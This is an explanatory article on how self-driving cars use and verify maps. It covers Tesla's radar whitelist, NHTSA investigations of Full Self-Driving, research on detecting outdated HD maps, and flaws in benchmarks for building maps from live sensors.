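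Metal reflects radar strongly, and a dish shape amplifies the echo, so a drinks can with its concave base facing the car may look like a large obstacle. Overhead structures are even harder to interpret, because the radar in cars of that period measured distance and closing speed well but height poorly. A sign above the road and a lorry stopped across the lane both get closer at the car's own speed, so the radar had trouble telling them apart.

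Dips make this worse. If the road drops 5 m over the 100 m before a bridge with 5 m of clearance, the underside of the bridge is level with the road at the top of the slope, so the radar of a car there detects a large metal object straight ahead. Tesla wrote that its navigation data and GPS heights were not accurate enough to tell whether the car would pass underneath, and that by the time the road tilted it was too late to brake.

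### How an object got onto the list

Tesla's new software drew six times as many objects from the same radar and combined snapshots taken every tenth of a second. A car at 30 m/s moves 3 m between snapshots, so a real fixed object should appear 3 m closer each time, while a stray reflection jumps about. That dealt with some false alarms, but a bridge is a real fixed object. For those, Tesla planned to use its customers' cars:

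1. The cars would note the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, and take no action.
2. The software would work out when it would have braked for each object and compare that with what the driver did.
3. The cars would upload the comparisons to Tesla's database.
4. If several cars drove safely past an object, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla would add it to a "geocoded whitelist", a list of harmless objects stored by location.
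5. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would start to brake gently on radar alone. The force would rise to full strength when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision.

The list could greatly reduce false braking. If a commuter passed 40 overhead structures a day and the car's radar misjudged one in 50, the car would brake unnecessarily about four times in a working week. A list covering 98% of the misjudged structures would reduce that to about once in three months. These figures are only an illustration, because Tesla published the plan without any count of false braking before or after.

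The method is clever because drivers do the labelling as they travel. A driver who goes under a gantry without braking has shown that it was harmless. However, drivers also get safely past real obstacles. Hundreds of cars might use another lane to pass a lorry that has broken down in the right-hand lane. Tesla would need to count only cars that passed in the same lane, or on different days, and it did not explain whether it did so.

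### Three ways the list could fail

In a 2016 road test, The Drive described the whitelist as a way to distinguish an overhead sign, which a car can ignore, from a lorry crossing its path. But an entry records only that something harmless is there, not whether anything else is. If a lorry breaks down under a listed sign, its echo comes from almost the same place as the sign's, so software that ignores echoes from that place will ignore the lorry too.

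The car has little time to correct this. Assume a speed of 30 m/s (67 mph) and hard braking on a dry road at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 m, which the car would otherwise cover in under two seconds. That leaves out any delay before the brakes act. If the radar can separate the lorry from the sign only at closer range, the car hits the lorry at these speeds:

| Distance at which full braking starts | Speed at impact |
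|---|---|
| 56 m | 0 mph |
| 50 m | 22 mph |
| 40 m | 36 mph |
| 30 m | 46 mph |
| 20 m | 54 mph |

The camera might still detect the lorry in time. But Tesla wanted radar to brake the car when the camera missed something, and the list would have removed that backup at every listed place. A better entry would store the usual strength and distance of the sign's echo, so the software could brake if a second echo appeared or the first grew stronger. Tesla's post doesn't go into that much detail.

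The second case is a sign that a road crew has taken down. Its entry does no harm at first, since there is no echo to ignore, but if a lorry later stops at that spot, the software attributes the lorry's echo to the removed sign. Nobody is likely to notice the error before then, whereas a missing entry makes a car brake for nothing, which annoys the driver and shows up in the data. Cars could report listed places where they detect nothing, and Tesla could delete an entry after several such reports.

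Finally, the recorded positions may be slightly off. If GPS errors put the entry and the car 5 m out in opposite directions, the echo comes from 10 m away from the expected point. The software therefore has to ignore stationary echoes for 10 m either side of each entry, or 20 m of road. With a listed object every 500 m, that is 4% of the road. A smaller zone would miss some signs, and the car would brake for them.

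A bridge has the same coordinates as the road that runs over it, so a car crossing it could discount a vehicle stopped there unless the bridge's entry also specified which road it applied to.

### Cameras without radar

Tesla removed radar from its new cars in 2021 and 2022. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to fit to every car it sells, so all of those cars can collect data. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, cited training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video to explain the decision to drop radar.

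Without radar, Tesla no longer needed a list of objects that confuse radar, but false braking continued. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in February 2022, covering 695,000 Tesla cars. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The agency found a correlation between some of Tesla's data and the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. This suggests the switch may have contributed to the false braking, but complaints also rose whenever the problem was in the news.

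Tesla changed the software in early 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action. A whitelist would have done little to prevent this kind of false alarm, because shadows move with the sun.

### The argument against HD maps

Miller recounts that Elon Musk argued against HD maps at a Tesla event in April 2019. Musk said that if a car depends on the map, "if anything changes about the environment, the car will break down". If the car doesn't need the map, he argued, making one is a waste of time. Musk also attacked lidar at the event, but that is a separate question, since a car can use lidar without an HD map or use an HD map with only cameras.

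The usual objection to HD maps is their cost, and keeping a map current takes many more cars than making it. The United States has about 4 million miles of public road. If one survey car could cover 100 miles a day, about 110 cars could record all of it in a year, which a large carmaker could afford. Repeating the survey every month would take more than 1,300 cars, and every week about 5,700, not counting the work of labelling and checking the results. Crowdsourcing from customers' cars would cut this cost, but it needs software that can recognize lanes and signs reliably, which is most of what a car needs to drive without the map.

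Even a map surveyed monthly would contain errors. If each stretch of road changed in some important way once every two years on average, about 2% of stretches would be out of date at any moment, and a trip over 50 stretches would have a 64% chance of including at least one outdated stretch.

Map coverage matters more to Tesla than to Waymo. Waymo chooses which streets its robotaxis serve, so it can map them first, but Tesla sells cars to people who expect the same features on any road.

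Musk's dilemma is strongest as an argument about testing. Every car will sometimes meet a street that has changed since it was mapped, so it needs software that can drive there safely. Software good enough for that street should be good enough for all the others. If the car usually relies on its map, though, the software for unmapped streets gets less testing in the conditions where the car depends on it. Waymo's collision with a utility pole showed how one safeguard can hide a fault in another.

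Waymo replies that the map is only one input, which live sensing can overrule. Another argument for maps is that dealing with an occasional changed street is easier than driving everywhere without a map, because a car can slow down or ask for help at one junction in 50 but not at all of them.

No company publishes the numbers needed to tell which side is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a car makes a dangerous mistake at one junction in 10,000 without a map, one in 100,000 with a correct map, and one in 2,000 with an outdated map. If the map is outdated at 2% of junctions, the overall rate with the map is 0.98 / 100,000 + 0.02 / 2,000, or about one in 50,000. That is about a fifth of the rate without a map, and about half of the remaining mistakes happen at the outdated junctions. The map would stop helping only if more than about 18% of junctions were outdated.

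If live sensing improved until the car without a map made only one mistake in 50,000 junctions, the map would no longer help, even with only 2% of it stale. But better sensing should also make stale entries less dangerous, so the map might keep some of its advantage. Musk's argument still seems likely to get stronger as the software improves, though in 2019 he was betting on software that Tesla did not yet have.

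### An early car that trusted its sensors

The idea of trusting live sensing over the map is older than Tesla's Autopilot. In November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars through the streets of a disused air base. DARPA gave each team a file of road positions, lane counts and junctions 24 hours beforehand, similar to the map in a satellite navigation device. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* (Leonard, How and colleagues, 2008) describes the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's entry, a Land Rover called Talos. When the lanes Talos detected differed from the file, it followed the lanes it detected.

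Talos finished fourth of the six cars that completed the course, driving about 55 miles in under six hours. Its problems came mostly from the sensing it relied on. The estimated lane sometimes jumped to a new position, and if the software could not find a path from there, the car began an emergency stop. On a steep gravel road, the software mistook the crest for a kerb, and Talos repeatedly sat still until a timer caused the software to ignore kerbs.

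One failure came from mixing the two sources. The file gave the width of a lane beside a parking area as 12 feet, but the real lane was over 30 feet wide and extended into the area. Talos correctly detected the real lane and moved to its edge, but its software still enforced a virtual fence around the parking area, so the car got stuck.

Before the final, the team added about 100 points to the file so that it matched aerial photographs more closely. Talos still gave priority to the lanes it detected, but its designers evidently thought a better map would improve its chances. Waiting for a timer to relax the rules was acceptable on a closed course with a top speed of 25 mph, but it would be dangerous on a freeway.

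More recently, other companies have also reduced their reliance on HD maps. Wayve, a British developer, says its driving software needs none. Miller describes its neural networks as turning video directly into driving commands, with help from GPS, inertial sensors and occasionally radar. In China, Huawei, XPeng and Li Auto announced city driver assistance in 2023 and 2024 that they said did not depend on HD maps. Like Tesla's, the Chinese companies' systems are for private drivers, who go wherever they like, so coverage matters more to these companies than to a robotaxi company.

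### Red lights and the junction in Joppa

Tesla's current system for private cars, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering about 2.9 million vehicles. It listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed.

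Nineteen of the reports were complaints or press accounts of FSD mishandling a red light, for example by failing to stay stopped or showing the driver the wrong colour. In six more, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and crashed. Other reports described cars entering oncoming lanes, or going straight on from a lane marked for turning.

Some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop, which would be odd if the cameras had simply missed the signal. The software may have applied another lane's green light to the car's own lane, a mistake that an HD map helps prevent by linking each signal to its lanes. Or it may have reacted to other cars starting to move. NHTSA has not given a cause.

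Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led the agency to suggest that the problem may be repeatable. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The 25 red-light reports form 300 possible pairs, and the country has roughly 300,000 junctions with signals, so the chance that any pair would share a junction at random is about one in 1,000. Busy junctions, or one driver reporting the same commute twice, would raise the odds, but a fixed feature of the place seems more likely, perhaps the angle of the signals, low sun or an error in the map data.

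NHTSA wrote that Tesla had "taken action to address the issue at this intersection", without describing the action. Electrek reported that Tesla had released an update for that junction and that it was unclear whether the company had told the regulator about the problem. If Tesla retrained its neural network on recordings from Joppa, cars should also do better at similar junctions elsewhere, but a special instruction for that location would work only there. Such an instruction would in effect be a map entry, much like the 2016 whitelist.

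FSD appears to use some map data. In December 2025, after complaints had risen to 62, the agency's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the version of the map data at the site of each incident. For crashes, it also asked whether what the system perceived had conflicted with the map. It further asked how the system generally handles such conflicts. Miller also writes that Tesla quietly added onboard mapping to help its cars work out their position. A car driving without HD maps may therefore still use a map, and an outdated or incorrect entry could still contribute to these failures.

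### Rail crossings

The investigation also covers rail crossings. Lambert's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) reported that a Tesla running FSD v14.3.7 failed to stop at an active crossing that August and, according to its driver, nearly drove into a train. A Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), adds that the car was moving at about 9 mph, with the crossing lights flashing and the train's horn audible, when the driver braked. A car braking gently from that speed, at 3 m/s², stops in about 3 m, so the software had enough time to stop.

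The same article describes earlier cases:

- In 2025, a Tesla in Pennsylvania turned onto the tracks while driving itself, and a train hit it.
- In March 2026, a Tesla using FSD in West Covina, California, went through a lowered barrier without braking.
- A month later, a Tesla in Texas broke a barrier seconds before a train arrived, and the driver accelerated across the tracks to escape.

NBC News counted more than 40 failures at crossings, and Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to investigate them. Many of these accounts come from drivers and their videos, and there is no figure for how many crossings FSD handled correctly. The reports do not link any of the failures to a map.

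A map could still help. Crossings rarely move, and the federal government keeps an inventory of them, so even an ordinary navigation map can include them. The car would still have to sense the position of the barrier and the state of the lights live, as it does with traffic lights. But a car that expects a crossing can slow down and not proceed until it has confirmed that the way is clear. This would be much safer than the 2016 whitelist, because a wrong entry would cause only a needless slowdown, and a missing one would leave the car no worse off than it is now.

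### The investigation in 2026

Tesla's answers to the December questions were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February after Tesla asked for more time to review thousands of records by hand, according to Reuters' *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026). A second extension gave Tesla until 9 March to submit crash data, including video, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). In a memo, NHTSA (2026) then gave Tesla until 13 April to answer the question about changes it had made to address the alleged defect. That question would cover the fix at Joppa.

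NHTSA has a separate investigation of FSD in fog, glare and dust. In March 2026, after nine incidents and one death, it upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, the more advanced stage of its process. The red-light investigation was still a preliminary evaluation in the March memo, so 凤凰网's description of it in August as one step from a recall fits the low-visibility case better.

### What map data Tesla's robotaxis use

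Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with safety monitors on board. Miller reports that the cars stayed within about 245 square miles. That boundary is a simple map that restricts where the cars drive, much as Waymo's map does. Little is public about what other map data the cars carry, or whether it includes individual lanes and signals.

Whether a car gets the speed limit from a sign or from a map matters in school zones, where the limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. If the car relies on hours stored in a map, it will get the limit wrong whenever the school changes its timetable and the map isn't updated. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency estimates that there are about 1,000 of these cars. Its summary, *Exceeds posted speed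 limits in active school zones* (2026), doesn't mention maps or give a reason for the alleged speeding.

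## Detecting that a map is out of date

Any company that gives its cars a stored map has to find where the road has changed since the survey, a task engineers call map change detection. The software uses the map, the car's estimated position and the sensor data so far to check whether the map still matches the road.

Knowing that its map is out of date is enough for a car to drive more carefully. To disregard the right part of the map, the car must also know which element changed, and to repair the map, someone must find out what is there now. *ExelMap* (Wild, Ericson and colleagues, 2024) points out that many detectors can't identify exactly which element changed. *SceneEdited* (2025) adds that in the 3D layer of a map, the new shape must still be found after a difference is detected.

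### Why it is hard

Real changes are rare, even for a company with a large fleet. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (2024), Bateman, Xu and colleagues at Nuro, a US developer of driverless vehicles, compared the company's 2020 and 2023 maps and searched its recordings for drives through the places that differed, in order to collect enough examples. Because changes are rare, there is little data to train a detector on, and most alarms can be false, as with reports of dark traffic signals on an ordinary day.

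A road can look different from its map even when the map is still correct. Lane paint wears off, snow covers it, and low sun washes it out in camera images, but the lane itself has not moved. Software also can't compare the map with a camera image pixel by pixel, because an HD map usually records that a line is dashed but not where each dash is.

An object that seems to be missing may also be hidden. If a queue of cars covers a crosswalk, the camera can't detect it, just as if a crew had removed the paint. Lidar can often separate the two cases. Suppose the map shows a crosswalk 30 m ahead. If the lidar measures a surface at 18 m in that direction, something is blocking the view and the car can't tell whether the crosswalk is still there. If the lidar measures the road itself at 30 m and the camera detects only bare tarmac there, the crosswalk has probably gone.

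Errors in a car's estimate of its position can make a correct map look wrong, and outdated landmarks can make that estimate worse. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm, measured the second effect in *RTMap*. When their software ignored map elements it judged outdated, the average sideways error in its position estimate fell from 0.163 m to 0.125 m.

### The Trust, but Verify experiment

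Lambert and Hays (2021) published the first public dataset of real map changes in *Trust, but Verify*. They searched thousands of hours of recordings from the test fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, covering more than nine months of driving in six US cities. Three panels of reviewers in turn identified, confirmed and described each change. The dataset has 1,043 recordings averaging 54 seconds, and more than 200 of them contain a change to lane markings or a crosswalk.

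That was too few to train on, so Lambert and Hays kept the real changes for testing. For training they took 799 recordings in which the map was correct and altered the map, which is much easier than faking a convincing image of a street. Their software made six kinds of edit:

- deleting a lane marking
- changing its colour
- changing its pattern, for example from double to single
- adding a bike lane
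- deleting a crosswalk
- inserting a crosswalk

Rules kept the edits plausible. A new crosswalk had to run straight across the road, be 2 to 4 m wide and barely overlap any existing crosswalk. New crosswalks were more likely to appear at junctions. Lane edits covered several connected segments, because real repainting often runs for tens or hundreds of metres.

The researchers tested two ways of lining up the map with the images. In the bird's-eye version, the software projected pixels from seven cameras onto the ground to make an overhead image of a 40 m square, then drew the map at the same scale. In the camera version, it used only the front camera and drew the map as it should appear from there, leaving out anything the lidar showed to be behind an obstacle. A neural network then received the map and the image as layers of a single picture. In the camera version, a network that instead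 processed the two separately and compared them only at the end did no better than guessing.

The score is the average of the share of changed frames the model flagged and the share of unchanged frames it did not flag. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Score on artificial changes | Score on real changes | Real changes flagged | Unchanged frames passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 84% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
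| Camera view, some inputs blanked in training | 84% | 73% | 72% | 74% |
| Camera view, map only | 84% | 54% | 38% | 71% |
| Bird's-eye view | 91% | 67% | 58% | 77% |
| Bird's-eye view, map only | 89% | 58% | 50% | 65% |

The map-only models in the table never received an image of the street, so they had no direct way to tell whether the road had changed. Yet in the camera view, the map-only model detected artificial changes as well as the model that had images. It had learned to recognize an edited map, for example by an odd asymmetry in the crosswalks or lane markings. On real changes, it did little better than guessing. A company that tested its detector only on artificial changes could greatly overestimate how well it works.

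The real-change scores for the camera view cover only changes visible to the front camera. When Lambert and Hays also counted changes beside and behind the car, the share that their best camera model flagged fell from 72% to 63%. Their scores combine lanes and crosswalks but mostly reflect lane changes, because 83% of the changed frames involved lanes alone. Du's group later tested the original method on crosswalks that crews had added or removed, and it flagged only 40% of the changes.

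Lambert and Hays left traffic signs and temporary changes, such as cones and barriers, out of their test because they thought the car's object detection should handle them. Waymo's cars have failed to respond to cones on freeways.

Lambert and Hays wrote that their models were still far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle, and their figures show why. They estimated that a car entering a 30 m square of city street finds a changed lane or crosswalk about once in 18,000 times. If a car checked each square once with their best model, it would flag 72% of the changed squares and 26% of the unchanged ones, so only about one alarm in 6,500 would be real.

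### What later studies have added

Changes to traffic lights are easier to detect than changes to road paint. *Diff-Net* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) comes from Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxis. The usual method was to detect the lights in an image, then match them against the map. If the detector missed a faint light, the method wrongly reported it as removed. Diff-Net instead compares the map and the image inside one network and sorts each light into one of three groups: missing from the map, wrongly on the map, or correct. On 44 clips of real changes to installed traffic lights in four Chinese cities, it chose the right group 81% of the time, against 56% for the older method. Diff-Net also uses memory of earlier frames, and without it the figure fell to 73%. The sample is small, and the study left out irregularly shaped lights.

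Artificial changes transfer badly, which *M3TR* (2024) attributes partly to edits that are logically inconsistent with the sensor data. *Mind the map! Accounting for existing map information when estimating online HDMaps* (2023) points out a different problem, that the Argo dataset labels a map as matching or not but doesn't include the corrected map.

In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) edited maps by hand to imitate real roadworks and drew corrected maps for real changes. They trained the same detector separately on scripted edits and on their hand-made ones. Its accuracy fell by 36.0 points between practice data and real changes when it was trained on scripted edits, but by 3.5 points when it was trained on hand-made edits. This mostly shows that practice scores on realistic edits are a reliable guide to performance on real changes. The detector's performance was still modest,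 at about 70% for telling changed scenes from unchanged ones.

Crosswalk changes remain difficult to detect. In the test by Du and colleagues, their model flagged 48.9% of the crosswalk changes, compared with 40.0% for the original method, but it correctly passed slightly fewer of the unchanged scenes (66.0%). The average of its two rates, 57.4%, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Other researchers combine detections from many frames instead of judging a single one. For *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) drove a golf cart with cameras and lidar around a San Diego campus. Their software counted how often it detected a line in each half-metre cell and kept the lines that recurred. It then compared the result with the old map in 30 m squares and flagged poorly matching squares for a person to review. At a junction under construction,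 the software correctly drew the part of the road that white barriers had narrowed, but nearby orange posts caused it to draw a muddled outline.

### Adding up the evidence from many passes

An older approach is to treat each pass as weak evidence and let it accumulate. The company keeps a probability for every element in the map and revises it as cars drive by:

1. Each element starts with a small probability of having changed since someone last confirmed it.
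2. When a car passes with a clear view, its software reports either an alarm or a match.
3. An alarm raises the probability and a match lowers it, by amounts that depend on how reliable the detector is.
4. If something blocks the view, the probability stays where it is.
5. Once the probability passes a threshold, the company removes the element or sends a person to check.

Suppose one element in 1,000 has changed, and the detector catches 90% of changes but wrongly flags 5% of unchanged elements. In a map of a million elements, 1,000 have changed, and the first pass flags 900 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 that have not changed. An element flagged once therefore has only a 1.8% chance of having changed.

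Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence that the map is out of date if each is independent of the last, because a false alarm then has only a 5% chance of recurring. A real change has a 90% chance of triggering each alarm, so every new alarm multiplies the odds of a real change by 18. The chance that the map is out of date rises to 24% after two alarms, 85% after three and 99% after four. If two cars raise an alarm and a third finds that the element matches the map, the chance falls from 24% to about 3%.

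Often the alarms are not independent. If a crosswalk is badly worn, every car will report it missing. A lorry that parks in the same place each morning can hide the same marking from each car, and low sun affects every car that passes at that hour. The cars also run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that four-fifths of the false alarms come from elements like the worn crosswalk, which set off an alarm on every pass:

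| Alarms in a row | Changed elements flagged each time | Unchanged, if alarms are independent | Chance of a real change | Unchanged, if most false alarms repeat | Chance of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 810 | 2,498 | 24% | 40,064 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 729 | 125 | 85% | 39,961 | 1.8% |

Three alarms with the same cause are no stronger evidence than one. A company that treated them as independent would be 85% sure that the map was out of date, and would be wrong about 98 times in 100. Reports from different days, directions and types of sensor are stronger evidence because they are less likely to share a cause. A record of how the element looked to earlier cars also helps, because another alarm means little if a crosswalk has been setting off alarms since the day of the survey.

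*FOCUS* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold without assuming that errors are independent. A simulated robot drives repeatedly through a virtual warehouse and updates its estimate of whether each object is still there or has been replaced. The researchers run it with nothing changed, record the highest score each object reaches by mistake, and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of those scores would pass it. The recorded scores include the effect of repeated errors, so such errors raise the threshold. The method requires runs in which nothing has changed, and a city street can mislead a detector in more ways than a warehouse can.

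The example also assumes a more accurate detector than the published figures show. The best camera model from *Trust, but Verify* would have to raise seven independent alarms in a row before the chance of a real change passed 50%. With the crosswalk figures from Du and colleagues, it would take 20 alarms.

### What the car does in the meantime

A car that detects a conflict has to act long before anyone corrects the map. Each possible response costs something if it turns out to be the wrong one:

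| Response | If the map is still right | If the road has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the map | No cost | The car may cross a new lane line or fail to yield at a new crosswalk |
| Follow the sensors | A tar seam or an old line may lead the car astray | The car drives correctly |
| Slow down | The trip takes longer and a driver behind may be caught out | The car has more time to look |
| Ask remote staff | The car waits and uses up staff time | A person can settle the question |
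| Stop | The car blocks the lane for nothing | The car avoids the mistake but still blocks the lane |

When the map and the camera disagree about some road features, the car can allow for both. If either one shows a crosswalk, the car can be ready to yield there, and a mistake delays it by a few seconds. But if they put the same lane line in positions a metre apart, the car has to choose one, and can look for other evidence such as the path of the vehicles in front.

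Whether the car should slow down after an alarm depends on how likely it is that the road has changed. If a needless slowdown does 1 unit of harm and driving at full speed past a real change does 200 on average, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a change is above 0.5%. A single alarm, which means a 1.8% chance, is therefore enough. But if the car passes 50 mapped elements per kilometre, a 5% false alarm rate means two or three needless slowdowns per kilometre, which is too many for passengers. The car could reduce the number by reacting only to elements that affect its own path, though a better detector would help more.

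Editing the shared map should require stronger evidence than slowing one car. A car that slows down by mistake affects itself and the traffic behind it, but deleting a real crosswalk from the map misleads the whole fleet. A sensible system would therefore slow the car after one alarm, but wait for several alarms or a human check before editing the map. In the meantime, it could mark that part of the map as doubtful so that the next car approaches with care.

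All of these responses depend on the change detector. Nuro's *Exploring HD mapping that scales* describes the traditional design, in which the detector runs during driving to catch differences between the road and a hand-labelled map. If it misses a change, the car keeps driving by the old map.

### How often roads change and how fast corrections go out

Lambert and Hays also estimated how often city streets change. They divided each city into 30 m squares and counted those whose lane markings or crosswalks changed within five months, leaving out squares that the fleet visited fewer than five times.

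| City | Squares that changed in five months, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

Pittsburgh's rate of change is almost ten times Palo Alto's, so a survey schedule that suits one city could be wasteful or dangerous in another. The figures exclude highways, signs, signals and roadworks, so the total rate of change is higher.

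At a rate of one changed square in 18,000, with each square 30 m across, a car would cross a changed one about every 340 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles a day would do so every three or four days. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about 300 encounters a day, many of them at the same places.

No robotaxi operator appears to publish figures like these for its own map, or to say how long a correction usually takes. Waymo has not said how many differences its cars upload or how soon the fleet gets the resulting changes. After the Phoenix pole collision, the corrected map took 16 days to reach every car, but that was part of a recall and may not be typical.

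The best recent figures come from Amap, Alibaba's navigation service, which covers 16 million km of road in more than 360 Chinese cities. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amap's updates cover about 10% of the national network each year. People used to check every result from three of the main steps, including working out how roads connect inside a junction. New software now sends them only 3% to 7% of cases, and Amap updates its map hourly instead of weekly. In regular samples, more than 98% of the results were correct.

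These figures don't measure how long a change on the street takes to reach the map. A vehicle first has to record the new layout, and another stage has to draw the road and lane shapes before the software can interpret them. Ning's group notes that the software depends on these shapes. Much of Amap's data also serves ordinary navigation, where a driver can make up for a mistake.

The share of a map that is out of date is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the time a correction takes. In Pittsburgh, with 6.8 changes per 1,000 squares in five months, a delay of 16 days would leave about one square in 1,400 out of date, and a delay of one day about one in 22,000. Both delays start when the road changes, so they include the time until enough cars have noticed. If a company waits for four alarms, robotaxis that use a street every hour can raise them in a morning. On a side street with one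 visit a week, that takes at least three weeks, however quickly the company then sends out the update.

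## Drawing the map from live sensors, with and without an old map

When part of a stored map is out of date, the car could instead use lanes that software draws from live sensor data, a method engineers call online map construction. The same software could also replace the stored map completely, as Tesla and several Chinese carmakers want. Most published models draw only lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. They leave out traffic lights, signs and speed limits, so even a perfect drawing would contain less than the HD map it replaces.

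### From camera images to lines

The usual method has four steps:

1. Cameras all around the car take pictures at the same moment. A neural network turns each picture into a grid of features, which are numbers describing what each patch looks like.
2. The software moves these features into a top-down grid centred on the car. A common size is 60 m long and 30 m wide with cells of 0.3 m, or 20,000 cells.
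3. A second network starts with a fixed number of slots, often 50 or 100. Each slot collects information from the top-down grid and produces a line of 20 points with a type and a confidence score, or comes out empty.
4. The software repeats this about 10 to 20 times a second. Many newer models also reuse features or lines from earlier frames.

In training, the software pairs each real line with the best-fitting slot and penalizes wrong types and misplaced points.

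The second step is the hardest, because a photograph does not record distance. The simplest solution is to assume the road is flat. Suppose a camera sits 1.5 m above the road and has a focal length of 600 pixels, which is plausible because models often shrink the images first. A point on the road *Z* metres ahead then appears 900 / *Z* rows below the horizon, which is 90 rows at 10 m, 30 rows at 30 m and 18 rows at 50 m. One row of pixels covers about 0.1 m of road at 10 m, 1 m at 30 m and 2.8 m at 50 m, so the image shows distant lines in little detail. The flat-road assumption also fails on hills. Newer models either estimate a depth for each pixel or learn which parts of the images belong to each top-down cell, but they still have only those few rows for the distant road.

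### How mAP works

Researchers score the drawings by mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. To decide whether a drawn line matches a real one, they measure the average distance from points on each line to the nearest point on the other. The drawn line counts as correct if this distance is below a threshold, usually 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m.

Suppose a street has four real lane dividers and a model draws five. Four of the drawn lines lie near different real dividers, and the fifth has no counterpart:

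| Drawn line | Confidence | Distance from the real divider |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 m |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 m |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 m |
| D | 0.6 | No real divider nearby |
| E | 0.5 | 1.2 m |

At the 0.5 m threshold, only A and C are correct. Going down the list in order of confidence, the share of lines that are correct is 1/1 at A and 2/3 at C. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of real dividers, which gives (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 42 out of 100. At 1.0 m, B is also correct and the score is 75. At 1.5 m, E is also correct and the score is 95. The average of the three scores, 71, is the average precision for dividers. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for dividers, road boundaries and crossings.

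So a score of 40 does not mean that 40% of the lines are right. The thresholds are also loose for driving, since the Ford group allowed only 0.33 m of total sideways error for keeping a car in its lane on a local road. *Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that MapTRv2, a widely used camera model, scored 75 for lane dividers at the 1.5 m threshold but 46 at 0.5 m. For larger areas, many papers switch to thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m, which raises the scores.

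### Test roads that the models had already learned

Most of this research uses two public datasets. nuScenes has 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 has 1,000 in six US cities. Their makers designed them mainly for detecting and predicting moving objects, and separated the training and test drives by time. But the drives cover only about 5 km² and 17 km² respectively, and the cars drove the same streets repeatedly.

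*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, measured the overlap between training and test locations. About 85% of test frames in nuScenes, and about 42% in Argoverse 2, were within 5 m of a training frame. A model can score well on such a frame by recognizing a building or a sign and reproducing the lines it learned for that spot. The title refers to this process, in which the model locates itself on a memorized map.

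The researchers split both datasets again so that the training and test streets were separate, and retrained leading models. Scores fell considerably, some by more than 45 points. Some accepted design advice changed too. For example, the method for moving features into the top-down grid seemed to matter less than earlier papers had reported.

A model that has memorized a street's layout becomes outdated when the city repaints the street, just as a stored map does. Nobody can correct a single line in the network, so the company has to retrain it. Memorized layouts might still be useful to a robotaxi company that serves only streets from its training data, so the old scores have some value. But they are a poor measure of how well a model maps new or changed streets, where a car would need live mapping most.

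### Current scores on unseen roads

In *ReSMap*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Hanyang University in Seoul report results on both versions of nuScenes. They retrained most of the models themselves.

| Model | Inputs | Original test roads | Unseen roads | Unseen roads, larger area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTracker | Cameras | 76.1 | 40.3 | 36.2 |
| MapTRv2 | Cameras and lidar | 69.0 | 36.6 | 29.8 |
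| DAMap | Cameras and lidar | 72.4 | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| SDTagNet | Cameras and SD map | 62.0 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| ReSMap | Cameras and satellite images | 84.9 | 54.9 | 54.7 |

The larger area is 100 m by 50 m and uses the looser thresholds. Most of the models had different amounts of training for different columns, so the gap between the first two scores reflects training differences as well as the leak. But MapTRv2 had over four times as much training for the test on unseen roads and still lost 32 points.

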